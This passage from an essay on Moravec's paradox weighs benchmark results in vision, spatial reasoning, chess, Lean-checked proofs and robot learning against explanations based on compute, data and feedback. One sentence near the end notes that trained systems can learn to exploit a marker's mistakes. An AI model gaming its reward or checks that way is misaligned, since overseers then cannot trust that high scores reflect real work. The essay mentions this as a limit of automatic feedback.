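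Within each kind of puzzle, the puzzles that took people more effort generally took models more effort too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlation became negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic took people the most effort and every model the least, while mazes took the models the most effort and people less than average. The reversal therefore depends largely on these two kinds of puzzle. Five kinds are too few to represent what people do, and another choice of five might have given a positive correlation. The researchers also measured effort differently, using time for people and tokens for models.

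A reader of the LessWrong post had suggested how such a reversal might arise. Suppose vision and symbol handling each have a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, and each step is many times harder than the one before. People might find level 8 easy and level 9 hard in vision, but level 0.5 easy and level 1.5 very hard with symbols. A computer that reached level 5 on both scales would beat everyone at symbols but fail many visual tasks that people find easy. Within each scale, people and computers would still agree about which tasks are harder. The numbers are invented, but the idea resembles Moravec's landscape and is compatible with the compute explanation.

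*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared children and vision-language models on six cognitive tasks. Tasks that were harder for children also tended to be harder for models, but within tasks, difficulty for the two groups correlated only slightly. This is the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found. Models did very well on vocabulary and very badly on mental rotation (imagining how an object would look from another angle). Whether the correlation between kinds of task is positive or negative seems to depend on which kinds the researchers include, as Narayanan's argument implies.

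The paradox holds up best on tasks that people find easy. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests how well AI agents operate ordinary computer programs. Of the tasks that should take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the agents. Of those that should take under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents, because even short tasks required them to read the screen and interact with it. *CogToM* (2026) tests how well models understand other people's minds. In its perception category, two experts agreed on every answer, but the models got fewer than 30% right. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 models did tasks that economists use to make volunteers work hard. They added numbers perfectly but were weak at counting the zeros in a table.

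Mertens and colleagues have the broadest sample, with 6,648 tasks, 41 models and more than 60,000 ratings. They counted a response as a success if a worker with experience of the job thought a manager would accept it without edits. Tasks that take people longer were slightly harder for AI, with a success rate about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take ten times as long. This is the opposite of the popular version of the paradox. But time is a poor measure of difficulty, since a tedious task can take all day. They also used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save time, and left out purely physical work, so their sample can't show whether folding laundry is harder for machines than writing a report.

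### What the paradox can still predict

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to when machines will learn it. Among tasks of the same kind, such as algebra problems, the ones people find harder will probably be harder for machines too, but human difficulty alone is little help in predicting which of two different kinds of task will be harder for machines.

Some forecasters have used the paradox to rank whole occupations. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, AI models scored about 19,000 O*NET tasks on four properties, including how much performance varies between people and how much data exists. Management and science came out among the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction among the least. The index has a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier one based on ratings of how much time language models could save on each task. This means the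 two sets of judgments agree, but it doesn't test either against what machines later did. The index also correlates negatively with three indexes made before ChatGPT, so forecasts of this kind can reverse when the technology changes.

The narrower claim does imply that when a job combines a step that symbols fully describe with one that requires seeing and handling things in an unprepared place, machines will probably master the symbolic step first. A robot bartender, for example, should be able to calculate the bill before it can clear broken glass. This prediction doesn't apply where engineers can simplify the surroundings, as they did for welding, and it doesn't specify when machines will master the physical step. The rest of a job's mental work may also be hard for machines, since settling an argument between two customers requires little dexterity but doesn't follow fixed rules.

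## How far vision, spatial reasoning and language have caught up

Researchers can test vision, spatial reasoning and language, three of the four abilities that Moravec's paradox describes as easy for people and hard for machines, without building a robot. Machines now match people at labelling photographs and holding a conversation, but they still fail many visual puzzles that small children solve. If a lack of computing power explains the paradox, adding more should have improved each skill, even if nothing else changed.

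### Labelling photographs

From 2010, research groups competed every year to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled examples from a collection called ImageNet. A program failed on a photograph if the right label was not among its five guesses. The best program failed on 28% of the photographs in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto failed on 15%, while the runner-up failed on 26%.

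The network's main ideas were decades old, but according to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, researchers only began to use graphics chips for AI around that time. The Toronto group trained its network for less than a week on two gaming cards, each with a peak speed of about 1.6 trillion operations per second, so the run used at most 1.7 × 10^18 operations. A computer running at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed would perform them in under five hours. A 1-MIPS computer, like those AI researchers used until 1990, would have needed about 50,000 years.

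The data were also new. ImageNet's creators collected pictures from the web and paid thousands of people online to check the labels, which nobody could have done in 1988. Labels alone were not enough, since contestants in 2010 and 2011 also had more than a million and barely improved. Computing power alone would probably not have been enough either, because the network had 60 million weights and tended to memorise its examples, even with 1.2 million of them. To prevent this, the group added shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs and randomly switched off some of the network's units during training. Moravec was right that seeing needs far more compute than chess, but the extra compute was useful only because the labelled photographs existed.

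By 2015 several programs made fewer errors on the ImageNet contest's photographs than Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who had an error rate of 5% when he labelled 1,500 of them himself. Some of his errors came from fine distinctions, and the categories included about 120 breeds of dog, so the contest partly measured expert knowledge. It did not test whether a program could see that a dog had gone behind a sofa, which a one-year-old can do without being able to name the breed.

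### Predicting the next word

Language models did not need paid labellers, because they learn by predicting the next word of a text, and the text itself contains the right answer. The six-word sentence "The dog slept under the table" provides five examples, one for each word after the first. Any book or web page can serve as training material. Good predictions require more than grammar. The word after "the capital of Peru is" depends on geography, and the number after "17 + 25 =" depends on arithmetic.

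OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion word fragments. That is 250,000 times the number of photographs the ImageNet contestants had, and the training took nearly 200,000 times as many operations as the Toronto network's. Compute and data again grew together, but this time the method changed too. Most language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. During training it processes all the words of a passage at once instead of one at a time, which suits graphics chips. The method was valuable largely because it let developers use more compute.

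No single contest marks when machines reached human level in language. GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but often drifted off topic, and ChatGPT made talking to a machine an everyday experience from the end of 2022. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then guessed which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, participants took it for the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is too short to expose many weaknesses, so the result shows human-level performance only in short conversations.

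### Puzzles for small children

A program can label a photograph correctly without locating the lines in it exactly. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests such basic visual skills with 388 picture questions that require little language or knowledge. The questions are based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The 22 kinds of question include following one line through a tangle, matching a figure to its shadow, and counting stacked blocks when some are hidden.

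Sixteen adults averaged 94.1% on the test. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about pictures and diagrams. Part of the difference is that models can answer many exam questions from knowledge alone. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which models reached 42.9% on MMMU without seeing the pictures.

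The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to groups of children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points. The comparison with particular ages is rough, because the test was short and all 80 children came from one school. The gap between models and adults on the full set is much more certain. No model counted the blocks correctly more than about a fifth of the time, while the adults never made a mistake. The best model connected lines correctly in 32% of puzzles, against 89.5% for adults.

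Models have improved much faster at reading clocks. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reviews the history of ClockBench, a set of 180 analogue clock faces that Alek Safar published in September 2025. Five people read 89.1% of the faces correctly, and the best of eleven models read 13.3%. The median error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. A random guess would typically be three hours out, so the model was getting some information from the picture. In April 2026, *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) reported a score of 50.6% for GPT-5.4, from Stanford's AI Index. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7%, compared with 90.7% for people.

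Illingworth thinks models improved because a clock face has a right answer and anyone can generate unlimited labelled examples. If developers did train on such examples, the improvement may have come from data, but better models in general could also explain it. Models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because Safar keeps the full test set private, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*.

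### Rooms, distances and what a picture implies

VSI-Bench, a widely used test of spatial reasoning, has more than 5,000 questions about videos of indoor scenes. Its eight tasks include estimating a distance, planning a route and recalling the order in which objects appeared (*Chain-of-Spatial-Thoughts*, 2026). People scored about 79% on a sample of the questions. *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) gives scores of 34.0 for GPT-4o, 49.1 for the chat version of GPT-5 and 52.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In November 2026, *SpatialMind* (2026) reported 72.3 for a model with about 10 billion weights built for spatial questions.

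That looks close to human level, but a model can answer many of the questions without watching the video. *SpatialDuet* (2026) also uses a stricter version of the test, which drops more than half of the questions and keeps the 2,362 that a text-only model cannot answer from patterns in the questions and answers. Specialised models also trail people on MindCube, which asks about a scene shown from several viewpoints. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) reports 76.2% for a model with 2 billion weights and 94.5% for people. General models did worse on a spatial visualisation task in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), where GPT-5.2 scored 50.0% and people about 79%.

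Other tests measure whether models can infer what a scene implies. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 questions about photographs and short videos that any attentive adult should be able to answer. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples, such as whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf and which way the wind is blowing a flag. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash got both wrong on all three attempts. On the whole set, people scored 93.1%, GPT-6 Astra 53.6%, Opus 5.5 44.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 40.8%. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

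The human score is high partly because of how the researchers built the test. They started with 3,466 questions and kept only those on which every reviewer agreed about the answer, so people find the remaining questions clear. They did not select questions for being hard for models, though, and GPT-6 Astra got only 6.6% right without the pictures. Elorian, which helped create the test, also develops its own models, so it has an interest in showing where existing ones fail. But *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) found a similar gap on a separate set of 8,000 questions, with the best commercial model 33 points below the human average.

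These BabyVision, ClockBench and Humanity's Sixth Sense scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which may well do better. Evidence about these newer models comes mainly from other tests. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. On a scale from 0 for random plans to 1 for perfect ones, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 75 for Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of understanding and planning for robots. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon also led a test of scientific images with 64%.

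Few adults practise drawing floor plans, and interpreting scientific images takes training. Matching people at these tasks is an advance in spatial reasoning, but it does not show that the newest models can count blocks or follow a line as reliably as a six-year-old.

### Why simple pictures remain hard

A typical vision-language model passes an image through an encoder, a network that turns each small patch into a list of numbers. The language model then processes these lists much as it processes words. It cannot recover anything the encoder discards, however long it reasons.

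Developers often train image encoders to match pictures with captions. OpenAI trained CLIP, an influential early example, on 400 million picture-caption pairs in 2021. A caption such as "two children flying a kite" mentions the children and the kite, but not how the string curves or which child is nearer the camera, so an encoder can match captions well without recording either detail. Physical Intelligence argues that machine perception still relies largely on captions and labels because they record what people readily put into words. On this view, vision also suffers from the shortage of data that holds back robot hands, since people seldom write down what everyone can see.

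Fine detail can also disappear when the encoder summarises each patch. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* found that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touches the labels, but often fail when it stops short and they have to extend the line. This makes the short hour hand harder to read than the minute hand. The hour hand turns only 30 degrees an hour, so a modest error in its direction can give the wrong hour.

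Chen and colleagues mainly blame reasoning in words, which they call the "verbalization bottleneck". When Gemini 3 Pro had to find a missing piece of a pattern, it described the candidate pieces with phrases such as "a narrow neck" and compared the descriptions, whereas a person would compare the shapes. It traced tangled lines by describing their turns, and switched to the wrong line where two crossed.

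### Changing one thing at a time

Some experiments vary one possible cause while keeping the rest of the system nearly the same. Besides the studies above, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, an earlier version of the clock leaderboard, is useful here because it lists two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL model, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first.

| What changed | Test and model | Before | After | Source |
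|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, from 8 to 235 billion weights | BabyVision, Qwen3-VL | 13.1 | 22.2 | Chen and colleagues |
| Size, from 3 to 72 billion weights | VSI-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL | 30.6 | 37.0 | *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* |
| Longer reasoning | BabyVision, Qwen3-VL 235B | 19.5 | 22.2 | Chen and colleagues |
| Longer reasoning | ClockBench, Qwen3-VL 235B | 39.4 | 14.4 | ClockBench |
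| Tools for examining the picture | 388 questions from Humanity's Sixth Sense, Claude Opus 5 | 30.8 | 51.3 | Guo and colleagues |
| Training on 1,400 similar puzzles | BabyVision, Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.1 | 17.9 | Chen and colleagues |

On BabyVision, a model with 235 billion weights scored 22.2%, only 9 points more than a version with 8 billion, though it was 29 times larger. At that rate, matching the adult score would take about eight more 29-fold increases in size. A trend can't be relied on to hold that far, and size is an imperfect measure of compute because the 235-billion-weight model uses only a fraction of its weights at each step. Size had no consistent effect among the small models, since a 4-billion-weight version did slightly better than the 8-billion one.

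Longer reasoning helped a little on BabyVision and hurt badly on clocks. The two Qwen versions also differed in fine-tuning, but GPT-5 showed the same pattern on clocks, scoring 32.8% in its chat version and 11.1% when it reasoned at length. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced more than five times as many reasoning tokens per question as Gemini 3.7 Flash but scored only 1.8 points higher, well within the margin of error. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 15 points higher than GPT-6 Sol while using fewer reasoning tokens. Something in its training must have improved, but we can't tell from the scores what it was. These results fit the idea that a model cannot recover what it missed in a picture by reasoning longer in words.

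Models benefited much more when they could use extra compute to re-examine an image. Guo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 inside Claude Code, which let it run programs and enlarge parts of a picture. Its score rose by 20.5 points, but it used about 44,000 reasoning tokens per question, roughly 15 times as many as when it answered in one pass. OpenAI's models gained only 5 to 7.5 points from a similar tool, Codex, and took far fewer steps. GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3% with Codex, the best result with tools. Video scores also improved when models saw more frames. GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points when the researchers showed it up to 500 frames instead of 10.

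Across four combinations of model and tool, the tools cut failures caused by a missed cue from 154 to 110, but failures in which a model mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space hardly changed, from 102 to 101. Guo and colleagues explain that enlarging a flat picture cannot restore its depth. But people judge depth from the same flat pictures, so the pictures must contain enough clues for someone who has learned to use them. Using tools more often does not always help either. In Artificial Analysis' test of scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored almost the same, 60% against 59%.

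Targeted training took comparatively little compute. Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,400 similar puzzles for about three days on eight chips, rewarding correct answers. Its score rose 4.8 points, slightly more than the 4.3-point advantage of a model four times its size. This supports the data explanation, but the model's score at following lines fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. The researchers suggest that the training mainly taught it to reason longer and more systematically in words, which helps little with tracing a curve.

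On VSI-Bench, small models with specialised methods have outscored a much larger general one. *SpatialMind* scored 71.5 with about 5 billion weights and 72.3 with about 10 billion, while the general Qwen2.5-VL model with 72 billion scored 37.0. *SpatialMind* added features that describe the geometry of the scene, so it changed the method as well as the training. *ViSRA* (2026) required no spatial training. It put a 7-billion-weight model inside an agent for analysing video and scored 52.2, 15 points more than the 72-billion-weight model on its own. A modern graphics card can run models as small as these, so at least on this test, a lack of compute did not hold back the larger general models.

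Two further experiments test whether a poor image encoder or having to answer in words explains the models' failures. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) described spatial layouts in text, so the models did not need an image encoder. People scored 74.42% and the models still did much worse, so a poor encoder cannot be the whole problem. Chen and colleagues asked image generators to draw the solutions to 280 puzzles instead of describing them. The best generator solved 18.3%, and none completed a maze or connected the lines correctly. Image generators are different programs from the models that answered in words, so the scores are not directly comparable, but drawing did not remove the difficulty.

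Pictures may still convey some things to a model better than words do. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked image generators to draw three clocks. When the request named no time, all three clocks showed 10:10, the time nearly always shown in watch advertisements, in 67% of images. When asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, twenty current generators got all three clocks right in 34% of images if the request gave the times in digits, and in 30% if it described the position of the hands in words. Adding a drawing of the correct dial to the description in words raised the success rate to 75%. The generators can therefore draw the hands in the right place, but a verbal description is not enough to make them do it reliably. Their success with the drawing does not show that they can tell the time, because copying a dial is easier than working out where the hands belong.

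## What computing power bought in games and mathematics

Extra compute improved vision models slowly and unevenly, but it has made machines better than the best people at chess and mathematics. In both subjects a computer can try something, check whether it worked and learn from the result without waiting for a person or a robot, so with more chips it can practise more.

### Forty-four million games of chess

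In December 2017 the London company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone. Deep Blue had relied on people's knowledge of what makes a position good. AlphaZero instead had a neural network that took in a position and produced a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the result. Its training repeated four steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it looks ahead 800 times, using the network to decide which continuations to explore, and then plays a move that this search favours.
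2. When the game ends, the rules determine whether it was a win, a loss or a draw.
3. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the choices of the search, and its forecasts closer to the actual results.
4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The loop works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Step 3 builds some of that advantage into the network, so the next search starts from better guesses.

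To train AlphaZero at chess, DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play 44 million games in nine hours. A person who played ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play as many. After four hours AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, then the leading chess program. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million.

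Chess suits this method because a computer can simulate it perfectly just by applying the rules, whereas a simulated wet plate is only as accurate as someone's measurement of how slippery the plate is. A program that plays itself also has an opponent of its own strength, so it never gets stuck losing every game and learning nothing.

### How a computer marks a proof

Unlike a game, mathematics has no opponent, but a computer can check whether a proof is correct. People write mathematical statements and their proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic.

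DeepMind's AlphaProof, introduced in 2024, trained on about 80 million statements that another model had translated from ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. For each statement, AlphaProof tried to write a proof or a disproof, and Lean accepted or rejected it. Training then made AlphaProof more likely to repeat the choices that had led to accepted proofs. Even a mistranslated problem was useful for training, because Lean could still check a proof or disproof of the statement as written.

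A program that learns from its successes cannot learn from a problem if every attempt fails. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof dealt with this by generating variations of the competition problems and training on those first. It solved three of the six problems but took up to three days, while the students had nine hours.

This feedback is easy to get partly because people spent years on the groundwork. Volunteers have built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proofs in Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where participants spent five eight-hour days on the last steps of a proof of the prime number theorem, and explains that later researchers can reuse the pieces. Some mathematicians now wait for Lean to check their proofs before they publish. In September 2026, according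 to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster released three results related to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but held back another because Lean had not finished checking it.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the primes are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it. The volunteers also confirmed that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, because a proof of a slightly different statement might not have settled the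 hypothesis.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a log of these checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It records that one independent checker took under 28 minutes, equivalent to about 10,000 lines of source code per second. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need almost 600 days to read the code.

Lean did not check all the work that led to the proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician.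 No existing program can tell whether an unproved idea is worth pursuing, so Alpöge's judgement may have mattered most where automatic feedback was missing.

Two weeks earlier a startup, Physical Superintelligence (PSI), had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns yes-or-no questions about a long string of 0s and 1s. When the string has a hidden pattern, a quantum computer can sometimes answer after reading it exponentially fewer times than an ordinary computer. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis suspected that quantum computers have no such advantage on random strings. They showed that this would follow if, whenever the quantum computer's answer varies a lot from string to string, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it. An ordinary computer could then read that bit, find the next influential one, and soon predict the answer.

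PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day and later improved the result twice. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, accepts the proof because Lean certified it and human experts had already worked through it. He does not know how much PSI's system contributed beyond the model, so the proof is weak evidence about what extra compute alone can do.

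On 24 November OpenAI released a preprint, with a Lean proof, on how many operations are needed to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used in every MRI scanner and mobile phone. The standard method, from 1965, takes about *n* log *n* operations for *n* samples. Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the preprint puts the minimum at about *n* times the square root of log *n*. A blogger rebuilt the Lean proof on a personal computer in about four hours, and the checker rejected a deliberately altered version of the theorem. For a million samples, the base-2 logarithm is roughly 20, so the number of operations could fall at most four- or fivefold. Maier expects practical software to change very little, because the theorem does not count the time spent moving data in and out of memory.

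These results are hard to explain as imitation of mathematicians. In October OpenAI published 372 results at once, including a way to multiply whole numbers in slightly fewer steps than specialists had thought possible. Harvey (2026) remarked in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that most of the other results "were at least supposed to be true". Selection is a more serious worry than imitation, since laboratories announce the problems their models solve and seldom mention the rest. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

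### Games that language models played badly

General language models have often been poor at formal tasks, although a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and chess programs have beaten everyone for two decades. In June 2025 ChatGPT lost a beginner-level game to Video Chess, a 1979 cartridge for the Atari 2600, a games console with a processor slower than the 1-MIPS machines of Moravec's early career. ChatGPT confused its pieces and lost track of the board.

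Transformers, the kind of network ChatGPT uses, can play chess well, so the design does not explain ChatGPT's poor play. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer on ten million games in which Stockfish had rated the possible moves. It had 270 million weights, far fewer than ChatGPT, and played at grandmaster strength without looking ahead. A large model that has learned chess mostly from text can therefore be much weaker than a small one trained on billions of rated moves.

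Long video games caused similar trouble. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took about 800 hours to finish Pokémon Blue, which children finish in about 30. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had completed the related Pokémon FireRed and proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks. Yet OpenAI admitted in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled by how badly the same model did on a set of two-dimensional puzzle games.

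ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games with no instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. OpenAI changed two settings, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and compress a long history into a summary. Without them, the model was like a player who has to work from brief notes after every move.

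The next model, GPT-6 Astra, came close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* makes it possible to compare the effect of memory with the effect of longer reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Score and cost with notes only | Score and cost with earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

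When the model kept only its notes, longer reasoning raised the score and lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer moves. Keeping the earlier reasoning raised the score much more, for less money, and left hardly any room for extra effort to help. If cost is a fair guide to compute, this change helped more than additional compute did. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with its reasoning kept.

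ARC Prize, which runs the test, also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. Shakey's designers had to supply such rules by hand. The ARC games are much simpler than a kitchen, since each screen is a grid of coloured squares and nothing moves until the player does. But working out the rules from experience is an advance on the planning programs that Moravec admired.

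### Was reasoning ever cheap?

Some people now reverse the paradox. They argue that early programs seemed good at reasoning only because a person had already written the problem in symbols, and that reasoning about ordinary life needs far more compute than Moravec's generation supposed. In 1991 Moravec rated the average computer roughly level with people at proving theorems, but the theorems it proved were short statements in a few symbols. Programs could not read a mathematics journal, notice a useful idea in another field or decide how to use it.

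The Riemann proof gives a rough idea of the difference. Grey Enlightenment, a personal blog, points out in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. We can estimate a minimum by assuming 20 word fragments per line and, as in the earlier estimate for conversation, 200 billion operations per fragment:

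- 17 million lines × 20 fragments = 340 million fragments
- 340 million fragments × 200 billion operations = about 7 × 10^19 operations

That is more than 400,000 times the 150 trillion instructions that EQP needed to prove its algebra conjecture in 1996, and it covers only writing out the finished proof once. It excludes the failed attempts, which probably used much more, and the training of the model.

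The reversed claim is right that "theorem proving" was never one skill needing a fixed amount of computation. Moravec placed it in the foothills of his landscape, among the tasks he expected machines to master fairly early. But machines proved their hardest theorems only after they had learned to label photographs and hold conversations. This order counts against Moravec's ranking of the tasks, but not against the compute explanation in general, which allows any task to turn out to need a lot of computation.

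The other half of the reversed claim, that movement takes little compute, rests on weaker evidence. Physical Intelligence's π0 runs on one gaming graphics card, but it does chores slowly and often fails, and nobody knows how much compute a robot would need to do them as well as a person. Comparing the compute used for a finished proof with the compute used for chores done badly therefore understates how much the chores require.

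### Cheap feedback and costly feedback

Computing power may turn into skill quickly wherever a computer can mark attempts easily and accurately, whether the task is formal or physical. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that a shortage of verifiers limits AI's legal reasoning, and Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

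Feedback has two costs, because somebody or something has to make the attempt as well as mark it:

| Task | Making an attempt | Marking it |
|---|---|---|
| Playing chess | A little computing | Automatic |
| Proving a stated theorem | A little or a lot of computing | Automatic |
| Writing a legal argument | A little computing | A lawyer has to read it |
| Picking an object out of a bin | Several seconds of a robot's time | Automatic, by camera |
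| Clearing a dinner table | Minutes of a robot's time | Usually a person has to look |

Video games test the hypothesis on skills that Moravec considered hard, because a player has to interpret a moving picture and react in time, but the game provides a score to learn from. In 2015 a DeepMind program learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score, and by 2020 its successor Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. For the skiing game it needed about 78 billion frames, equivalent to 41 years of continuous play, whereas the human testers had practised for about two hours. Machines learned far less efficiently than people, as they do with language, but computers could run enough attempts to make up for it. The same is true of robots that learn to walk in simulation.

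Robots learning to pick objects out of a bin practise slowly, even when their attempts are scored automatically. In 2016 a group at Google that included Sergey Levine had up to 14 robot arms practise for two months, with cameras and sensors to detect whether each arm had picked something up. The arms improved over 800,000 attempts, but AlphaZero played that many games of chess in about ten minutes.

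Legal work is the opposite case. A model can produce a thousand arguments in an hour, yet legal work came last in the survey by Mertens and colleagues. Strict marking may explain part of its low rating, but the feedback hypothesis predicts that rating, whereas the view that abstract work is easy would lead us to expect a high one.

Mathematics includes work that no computer can mark well, such as writing a proof that readers can follow. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. Lean, which checks whether a proof is correct but can't measure whether a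 reader can follow it, had certified the proof.

Checking answers quickly and automatically is not enough by itself. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any of the thousands of problems known as NP-complete, such as Sudoku on ever larger grids, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly. Stock forecasts can also be checked automatically against market prices, but machines remain bad at predicting those prices because a good forecast can lose money by chance and traders quickly eliminate any pattern they find by trading on it. To learn, a machine needs some early successes and scores that depend more on skill than on luck.

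Conversation is hard for the feedback hypothesis to explain, because nobody can automatically mark whether a reply is kind, funny or sensible, yet machines learned to talk before they learned to handle dishes. A defender can answer that next-word prediction can be marked automatically, and that machines learned good conversation as a by-product. That is probably true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to distinguish from the view that machines learn whatever people have recorded in quantity. The hypothesis adds most to that view where machines have gone beyond what people recorded, as they did in chess and at the end of the Riemann proof.

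Developers can try to make feedback easier to get by having one model mark another's legal arguments or by pointing a camera at a cleared table. But training rewards whatever earns a high mark, including answers that exploit the marker's mistakes. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a program that judges legal arguments or cleared tables.

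## How well robots now walk, drive and handle objects

Movement, the last of the four abilities on the easy side of Moravec's paradox, involves several skills that machines have learned at very different speeds. Humanoid robots now run faster than any person, and driverless cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers. Robots have become much better at handling objects since 2024, but none can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and reliably clear the table.

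### Learning to walk in simulation

In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia used a single graphics card to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty. The resulting program then worked on a real robot. They used reinforcement learning, and a typical training run repeats four steps:

1. A simulator creates thousands of copies of the robot, with the same weight, joints and motors as the real one, and places them on simulated ground.
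2. About fifty times per second, a small neural network receives each copy's joint angles, its tilt and the speed it should be moving at, and chooses a target position for every joint.
3. The program awards points for moving at the requested speed and deducts points for falling, jerking or wasting energy.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights so that movements that earned more points become more likely.

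If 4,000 copies walk at normal speed for an hour, they gather 4,000 hours of practice, or about five and a half months of continuous walking.

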